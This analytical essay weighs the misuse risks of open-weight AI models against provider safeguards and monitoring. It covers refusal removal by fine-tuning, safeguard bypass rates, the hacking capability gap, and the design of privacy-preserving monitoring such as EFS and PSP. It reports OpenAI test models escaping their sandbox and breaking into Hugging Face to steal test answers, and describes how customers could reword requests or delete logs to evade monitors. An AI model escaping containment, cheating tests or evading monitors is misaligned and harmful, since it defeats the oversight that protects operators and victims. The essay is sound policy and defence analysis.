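Some defences did work against a weaker attacker, who could take at most 64 training steps with data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned it, a defence called Booster cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers might benefit from such defences because it could enforce similar limits, but nobody can enforce them on a person who has downloaded the weights.

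*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes that the provider freeze, encrypt or otherwise protect a small part of the model that matters for safety, while users can train the rest. The proposal does not cover attackers who remove or replace the protected part, on the ground that this would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Such a model is no longer fully open, and freezing weights protects little unless something stops users from unfreezing them.

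*DETER* suggests that resistance to fine-tuning is easier to build during training than afterwards. In a model with a billion parameters, undoing a standard method of suppressing knowledge after training took only about one and a half times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, still concludes that the available safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a user can make.

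### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer that expects its safeguards to fail can assess how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the danger level the company calls "High", and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

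In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of a skilled team that had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to reduce the model's refusals to nearly zero without damaging its abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

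They compared these versions with three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model.

The biology version did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test. In simulated computer networks, which require a long series of steps, none of the models succeeded without hints.

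OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", and its internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b was too, even after this fine-tuning. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore expected the release to add little danger, and published the weights.

The experiment was a serious attempt to estimate the worst case, and it had an unusual advantage because the attacker could use a leading laboratory's training methods. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss would add. They may also have understated what gpt-oss would add, because they did not try using extra pretraining to restore the biology data that had been filtered out, and they used fairly simple tools around the model.

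The result also becomes less reliable over time, because an attacker can fine-tune the August 2025 weights with methods developed since then. The margin was not clearly wide to begin with, since a few weeks before the release OpenAI had decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT Agent, one of its hosted products, as "High" in biology.

A more basic problem comes from comparing each release with existing open models. Each developer can truthfully say its release adds little to what is already available, but a series of such releases can take open models past a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase. That would sometimes mean withholding a model that is only slightly better than one anybody can download, which a company may find hard to justify to its shareholders.

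Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. The November 2026 framework calls these tests a necessary step. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model, so one company could release, with little testing, a model that another considered too dangerous. For example, Meta had just released its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

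### Pathogens, hacking and fraud

Filtering training data suits subjects like the engineering of pathogens, where the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in a small share of documents. It has much less effect on a model's general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that removed toxic or harmful text from the training data and sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it, but cannot reconstruct a laboratory procedure from general knowledge.

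Fraud and propaganda are hard to prevent by filtering training data, because the skills they require don't come from a small set of documents. A romance scam, for example, needs a model that writes warmly and remembers what the victim said yesterday. Protection against these harms in an open model therefore comes mainly from trained refusals, which users can remove.

Hacking is harder still, because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security as an unsolved problem for data filtering. Tamper-resistant training has the same problem. If the harmful examples are mostly competent programming, a developer who raises H will probably also raise C and end up with a model that is bad at code.

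The gpt-oss experiment shows that little of this skill is specific to hacking. Removing refusals did not help, because the original model never refused in the hacking tests. Looking things up on the web helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures had ordinary causes, such as misusing a tool, wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Developers want to correct these faults for customers who write software, and each correction also makes the model better at hacking. For this kind of misuse, testing before release is the most useful of the three responses, but it only helps if the developer is willing to withhold the weights.

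Filtering risky biology out of the training data has an advantage for customers who want independence, because it needs no logs or connection to the developer and so works on an isolated network. A foreign ministry that uses its model to summarise cables will hardly notice that the model knows little virology, but a public health laboratory would. Developers could offer the laboratory a different version of the same model, because some newer training methods confine a risky subject to a removable part of the weights. Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used one such method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and it worked better than filtering when some of the training text was mislabelled. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports a related method that produces versions with and without several sensitive abilities in one training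 run. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, this method removed those abilities about as well as filtering.

A developer could publish the reduced version and give the full one only to laboratories it has checked. Each of those laboratories would then have to keep the full model's weights from leaking. A laboratory that does not want that responsibility could use the reduced model and supply the relevant papers in the prompt, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* handled such material well.

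## Whether provider controls still prevent misuse when capable open models exist

An attacker who can download a capable model and strip out its refusals doesn't need an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. Some critics conclude that provider controls have lost most of their point. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier. Uren read a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that nobody can now keep AI's offensive hacking abilities out of malicious hands, and agreed with it. The argument has three steps:

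1. An attacker whom a provider blocks will switch to an open-weight model.
2. That model is nearly as capable, so the attacker loses little.
3. Blocking and monitoring therefore burden only people who obey the rules.

Most of the evidence on all three comes from cybersecurity.

### Where blocked attackers go

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used agentic frameworks, programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack with little supervision. Developers had originally written these frameworks for authorised security testing. The agency said the attacks cost little because the frameworks were easy to get and attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

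Some attackers use open models. Others apparently still pay for illicit access to hosted ones, which would make little sense if a free download served them equally well. Attackers also steal access. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to AI providers, within 36 hours and targeted the databases that hold provider keys. A stolen key also saves money, so this doesn't prove that the thieves wanted a stronger model.

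There is no good count of how many banned users switch to open models. Sophos explains that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the records investigators examine after an attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that skilled attackers may choose open models from the start to avoid monitoring, in which case no provider could ban them.

Price may draw attackers to open models too. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Running an open model can still be difficult. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 accelerator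 chips to run it. An attacker without such machines has to rent them or send requests to a company that hosts the model, and that company could run its own checks.

The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though that could change if someone builds a quieter one.

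Attackers don't need the best model for this work. Even perfect controls on hosted models would have left much of it possible, although shutting down the resellers would have removed one source of supply. The timing also points towards open models. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. GLM-5.3, an open model much better at hacking than its predecessor, had come out in August. However, the timing is only suggestive, because the frameworks may matter as much as the models they run on.

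### How far open models lag

Evaluators usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model whose results an open model matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI did this with 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. One network, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

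Epoch AI combines many tests into an overall index and has a separate index for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* applies the hacking index to GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested GLM-5.2, and the last column in CAISI's rows is the difference between release dates.

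| Ability | Evaluator | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | Varies | 4 months on average |
| Overall | CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| Hacking, overall | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
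| Hacking, simulated networks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking, overall | Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Best available | Varies | About 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability has narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of that range, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

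The method has some biases. *How far behind are open models?* describes a "winner's curse", in which the first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky result. Evaluators typically test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to get lucky early, which makes the lag look longer than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

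A lag in months also doesn't measure the size of the gap. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. When CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average.

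The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to see what the models could do. An attacker with an ordinary account would get much less from them, and might well do better with an unprotected open model. That supports the claim that blocked attackers will switch, but the safeguards still limit what they can do, because without them the same attacker could use a model that succeeds at half of those 41 tasks.

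Many attacks need less than that. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model identified what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A user who merely opened a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords.

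GLM-5.3's own safeguards would do little to prevent this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI and AISI likewise found that the safeguards of another model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting attacks.

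Open models are capable enough to attack known flaws and poorly defended networks, but the strongest closed models keep a large advantage on harder targets. That advantage may not last long. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contains no planted flaw. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, attackers could have open models with similar abilities between April and July 2027.

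These figures don't apply to other kinds of misuse. There seems to be no comparable figure in months for biology, where an open model could trail by much more if its developer filtered the training data. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, but that finding is about the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

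### How safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators

A July 2026 intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face became the usual example of safeguards hurting defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The system then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI tools detected the pattern in its security records.

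The investigators wanted AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the attacker's data, or the credentials it referred to, left the company.

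GLM-5.2 was months behind the most capable models, but it was good enough to analyse the records. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a self-hosted model before they need one. It also says the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it gave its feedback to the providers.

Hugging Face did not know at the time which model the attacker had used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages and escaped through it. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

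The intrusion is weak evidence that attackers have moved to open models or that product safeguards fail, because it involved neither a customer evading a ban nor a criminal downloading a model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because the attack was so conspicuous.

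The incident is better evidence that provider controls hinder defenders. Willison, a software developer and blogger, called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. But this is only one case. Commey points out that the providers that refused are unnamed, nobody has measured how often providers refuse such work, and nobody ran the same investigation with both kinds of model.

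The burden on the investigators came from blocking rather than monitoring. A provider that knew who they were could have let their requests through and relied on its records to catch any abuse. The investigators might still have objected to sending live credentials to another company, but they could have chosen whether to do so.

### Trusted access and its limits

Providers have begun to offer such a choice to defenders they have vetted. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. OpenAI encourages defenders to join its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It added Hugging Face after the intrusion, when the urgent work had already been done with GLM-5.2.

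Trusted access can prevent refusals for an organisation that joins in advance, and it gives up much less protection than publishing the weights. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and a large bank can presumably prove what its security team does more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program can. The June suspension also showed that a government may influence who gets access, since the first partners to regain Mythos 5 were American.

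An attacker who breaks into an organisation may also have stolen its keys, and a key for a less restricted model would be more useful for attacks than an ordinary account. Commey proposes an emergency mode in which a provider authorises identified investigators for one case, in an isolated workspace with logs that nobody can secretly alter, and tests in advance whether stolen credentials would defeat it. Alternatively, the organisation can run a model it has already vetted. This needs no approval during a crisis and keeps the evidence in-house, but the organisation has to maintain the machines and may have to accept a weaker model. A small hospital would probably lack the hardware, so it would benefit more from emergency access to a hosted model.

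### A model of who gets delayed

Commey turns the dispute into a mathematical model. A laboratory has a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and it can choose one of four policies:

- keep the model under controlled access;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later;
- publish the weights at once with safeguards that users can remove;
- publish them at once with minimal restrictions.

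The model covers three groups. Sophisticated attackers can steal an AI model, train their own on a hosted model's answers or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is freely available. The third group is the many defenders the laboratory has not selected for access. If the laboratory withholds its AI model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. A group with acquisition rate λ waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's example sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

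The time each group then spends with the capability, counting later years for less, is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

where ρ is the rate at which future years lose weight. With Commey's value of 0.35, the attackers get 2.09 discounted years and the defenders 1.90. Withholding gives the attackers more time with the capability than the defenders whenever their λ is higher, and for no other reason.

Publishing the weights helps each group only if it would not have found a substitute anyway. If the model is worth one unit to everyone, publication raises a group's expected capability after t years by

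e^(−λt)

After one year, the gain is 0.39 of a unit for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers have a λ close to zero, so they gain almost the full unit. The calculation therefore favours release when the attacker is a well-equipped spy agency, but counts against it when the attackers are amateur criminals.

To rank the policies, Commey adds up the benefits of access, subtracts the harm from misuse and any advantage attackers gain over defenders, and then subtracts a one-off cost for weights that nobody can recall. In the example, giving selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years scores best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access comes third. The head start helps only if those defenders protect their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. The probability of that is

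μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the chosen defenders deploy their protections, λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With μ at 2.5, as in the example, the head start has about a 72% chance of success. With slow defenders and fast attackers (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), a one-year head start has an 11% chance, and an unlimited one would barely raise it.

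Commey chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a defenders' head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values Commey allowed, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

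The result depends most on the assumed benefits of open access and the amount of opportunistic misuse. Controlled access was the better option in 31.5% of cases when the benefits of release were smallest and 6.5% when they were largest. It was better in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was lowest and 38.2% when misuse was highest. Someone who expects many amateur attackers and few benefits from openness can therefore accept the model and still prefer provider controls.

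Commey's model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. By that standard, a laboratory that withholds a model no better than GLM-5.3 mostly delays people who can't run GLM-5.3, and existing open models have already helped many amateurs. Attackers who have GLM-5.3 can already turn Firefox fixes into exploits, but they may still be unable to break into a well-defended network. Withholding a much stronger model delays that second ability, but Commey's model cannot represent a substitute that is adequate for one task and inadequate for another.

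### What the delay buys, and what providers learn

AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Glasswing suggest that defenders can make good use of this time. But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and the Firefox experiment shows that attackers can learn where to look from a published fix. Four to seven months is ample time to update a browser but may be far too short to update hospital equipment or power station control systems.

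People who disagree about open release also disagree about what that difference in speed means. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, since a technology company with its own security team benefits a good deal from GLM-5.3, while a hospital without one mostly faces new attackers.

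Monitoring also teaches providers about the attackers who keep using their models. When Anthropic studied accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, the most dangerous users differed from the rest in the kinds of technique they asked for, but not in whether they used an API or a coding tool. Anthropic expected that as more attackers learned the same techniques, the software they built around a model would become the better warning sign, as it had been in the 2025 espionage campaign. By November the NCSC was naming six attack frameworks of this kind.

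A provider learns about attackers' methods only from people who use its own models. The NCSC's November warning drew on reports from organisations that had suffered incidents. If more attackers move to open models on their own machines, defenders will have to learn about new methods mainly from victims, after the attack has begun.

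## Monitoring when the customer keeps the logs

If the customer stores the prompts and answers and lets the provider's software read them, the provider can search weeks of traffic for misuse without holding that traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced such systems in late summer 2026. The model still runs on the provider's machines or a cloud company's, so neither system is self-hosting. They suit a customer that would accept a hosted model if the provider's staff could not read its prompts and answers.

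### How the 30-day rule came and partly went

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models". This changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but it affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention. They could still have zero retention for older models but had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use covered models, which on Microsoft's cloud meant opening a separate subscription, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

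Anthropic gave the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read a stored conversation. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Many regulated firms still objected. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to tell its clients and amend its contracts, and strict rules often govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that customers would dislike the logging requirement and that it could hurt the business if competitors didn't follow, but called it "essential" against attacks that span many requests, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic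 requires data logs*.

On 19 August, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related requests while preserving the customer's zero data retention. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and in another asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it.

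Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) thirteen days later. Competition probably played a part. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the design was older than OpenAI's preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic had spent months on it with eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which brings together the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

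### What customers can use now

As of early December 2026, 30-day retention is still the default for every covered model, including Fable 5.2. Anthropic is admitting customers to EFS in phases, and applying does not guarantee admission, according to its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

Until EFS is available to them, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this as a temporary arrangement that the company can change or withdraw, for instance after misuse. The real-time classifiers and the usage policy still apply, but Anthropic is temporarily giving up the stored data it called essential in August. The risk is probably modest because Anthropic chooses who qualifies, though attackers can steal keys from reputable companies too.

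OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. Its developer documentation now lists zero retention with PSP as an option, which requires customers to set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. A second version, Private Retention with PSP, keeps the encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI may move a customer to this version for a particular model by giving written notice, and it doesn't commit to any specific grounds for doing so. A customer that chose OpenAI in order to keep its own logs might therefore lose that control for the newest model.

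### One suspicious pattern in each system

An EFS customer can store its prompts and answers in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, encrypted under its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Any flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a firm that chooses only the storage may still be subject to human review by Anthropic. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading and exporting the data.

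PSP similarly keeps content on infrastructure the customer controls and uses automated systems to compare related requests. The customer gets the full alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and may choose to share the text.

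| | Anthropic's 30-day default | EFS with all options on | Zero retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account | On infrastructure the customer controls |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who operates the monitor | Anthropic or the cloud company | Anthropic | OpenAI |
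| Who gets the alert | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer, in full |
| What the provider learns | The flagged text, except where the cloud company does the review | Nothing that Anthropic has specified | Category and severity |
| Who can close the account | Anthropic or the cloud company | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI |

The monitor sees the text even when the customer holds the keys. Software can't find a pattern in prompts encrypted this way without decrypting them, so the customer has to let the monitor use the key. Holding the key gives the customer a record of each use and the ability to withdraw permission.

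Neither company's announcement specifies where the monitor runs. Anthropic mentions charges for moving data out of storage, which suggests that at least some text is sent to the monitor. That would matter to a customer whose rules forbid the text from leaving the country. If the monitor runs on the provider's machines, the customer also has to trust the provider not to copy the text, unless something like an attested enclave can prove which software is running there.

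### What a provider can do with a category and a severity

In August, before EFS, Greyhound Research's chief analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia, said that OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, while Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). With EFS, Anthropic now lets the customer hold both the case and the alert, which goes further than OpenAI's position.

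OpenAI's signal lets it enforce its rules without the customer's help, but gives it little evidence to act on. In the invented example of 500,000 accounts, about 380 honest security researchers collected as many flags as five criminals. OpenAI would see roughly the same category for all of them, and perhaps the same severity. It could suspend them all and wait for appeals, but that would punish the researchers. It could also ask each customer for an explanation, but a competent criminal would supply one.

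Anthropic leaves this sorting to customers, who can do it better; a bank, for example, knows whether it hired a penetration tester. But Anthropic has not announced that it will receive even a count of the flags. It can still close an account, and it can presumably still see individual requests blocked by its real-time classifiers, but it may never learn of the patterns that EFS was built to find.

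Both systems make it harder for a provider to learn from misuse, because its investigators depend on customers to send them examples, and a company that has just suffered a breach may not want to share them. Attackers can also spread their work over keys stolen from several companies, so that each victim sees only part of the attack. OpenAI can at least notice similar signals from different accounts at about the same time. Anthropic's monitor would have to compare different customers' logs, and banks might not agree to that.

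### A stolen key at a bank

Suppose a thief copies a bank developer's API key and uses it to search other companies' networks for weaknesses. Criminals have kept using a stolen key for weeks, so a few weeks of logs would be useful.

EFS works well in this case, where the bank wants the thief out as much as the provider does. Its monitor may detect that the key is being used for unfamiliar work. The bank's security team can then ask the developer, check the office's own records and cancel the key without interrupting anyone else. Anthropic's investigators could not have established so quickly whether the key was stolen, even with the full text.

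OpenAI's extra signal helps if the bank is slow to respond. A high-severity alert on a Saturday night might go unread at the bank until Monday, and OpenAI could suspend the key or the account in the meantime. But suspending the bank's whole account over a false alarm would do real damage, so OpenAI would need a way to act against a single key and a person at the bank to call.

Two weaknesses remain even when everybody means well. First, the thief may also have got into the bank's cloud account and could then tamper with the logs and alerts. The bank would do better to keep them in a separate account, in storage that nobody can overwrite for a fixed period. Second, the companies under attack may not be warned. Under the old rule, Anthropic could read the logs and tell them. Now the bank holds the evidence, and its lawyers may hesitate to disclose that attacks on thirty other companies came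 from its account.

### When the management is the offender

The French advertising company that used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites and the Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps both did this work as a business, so an alert about it would go to the people who had ordered it. They could ignore the alert, or use it to learn which requests the monitor flags and reword later ones. EFS may not monitor for this kind of misuse at all, since Anthropic names only cyber and biological capabilities and stolen credentials as examples.

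The platform that used a zero-retention service to hide life scientists' requests is a harder case. If it had been an EFS customer, the monitor might have detected the pattern and reported it to the platform itself. Anthropic's main protection is to keep such companies out. It limits the temporary zero-retention offer to internal use, except for products whose makers have agreed terms with it, and it vets applicants for EFS. Vetting works reasonably well for a large American bank, which has public accounts and its own regulators. It works less well for a new biotechnology firm, and hardly at all for a foreign intelligence service that won't describe its work.

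PSP does better in these cases because OpenAI can act without persuading the offender. A company that runs fraud is unlikely to win an appeal by sending OpenAI its prompts, and if it refuses to send them, OpenAI can leave the ban in place. But an honest law firm may also have good reason to refuse, and it could stay banned too. PSP's fairness will depend on how often its alerts are wrong, and OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate.

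American banking law contains a partial remedy. US banks monitor their own customers' transactions and must report suspicious ones to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury, without telling the suspect. If the suspect is a director or executive officer of a national bank, the bank must inform the other directors and keep the matter from that person. An AI provider could likewise require a large customer to name a recipient for alerts outside management, such as the board's audit committee. That would help against a rogue division, but not against a small company whose owners are all involved.

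### Missing records and outside checks

A customer that holds the logs can also delete them. The Stack reports that EFS customers store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic has not published the length of its rolling window, which greatly affects the chance of an alert. If an intruder's requests trigger a classifier at random, once every four days on average, and the monitor raises an alert after five flags, the chance that a given 30-day window contains at least five flags is about 87%, compared with about 3% for a seven-day window.

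The provider could detect deletions without keeping any text. Each time the model answers, the provider would compute

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The provider stores only the fingerprint from the start of the window and the latest one. When the monitor reads the customer's logs, it repeats the calculation. If somebody has removed or changed a record, the last fingerprint won't match the stored one. The provider can't recover the missing text, but it can stop serving the customer until it gets an explanation. This works only because the provider runs the model and sees each record once. On an isolated network, the customer could produce a complete and consistent set of false logs. Neither announcement describes such a check, though either system could include one.

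Customers worry about the opposite, that the monitor sends out more than the provider promises. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible and that verification is the difficult part. An outside audit could test the provider's promise. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, published an audit of Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud system meant to process personal data without exposing it to Google. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days examining the overall architecture, the encrypted channels and the safety modules, but the confidential computing platform built on AMD's processors was outside their scope. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement mentions a comparable review.

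On 16 November OpenAI began "embedded assessments", in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from a secure environment on site, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover conflicts of interest and publication. PSP could fall within that scope, but a general assessment of monitoring wouldn't tell a bank whether its own text stays private. Software updates complicate any audit, since the provider may change the monitor after the auditors leave. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds infrastructure for private monitoring, counts updates, appeals and the handling of incidents among the unsolved problems.

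### A domestic monitor

A third party could read the flagged text. A French hospital might send its alerts to a French health regulator, whose staff would read the relevant conversations, question the hospital and tell the American provider only whether to suspend the account. That decision would be better informed than one the provider could make from an alert's category and severity alone. The text would stay in France, and dishonest hospital managers could not suppress the alert.

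The regulator would need a legal right to read the text, staff who understand both medicine and hacking, and people on call at night. It would also need the provider's detector, or at least its output, because a public agency could hardly build a good one alone and keep it up to date. The provider would have to trust the regulator's answer. It might trust a regulator in France but not one in a country whose government runs its own hacking campaigns. If the customer is a ministry, a regulator under the same government may not be independent enough for the provider to rely on.

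No government appears to run such a scheme for AI prompts. The AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States test models and safeguards, but they have no general power to read customers' traffic. The closest working example is AWS's review of Fable traffic on Bedrock, in which a third party monitors the traffic and the developer sets the conditions. Because AWS is American, this arrangement gives a European customer little protection against American courts. A European cloud company could offer the same service on the same terms if Anthropic agreed to let it host the model or at least review the logs.

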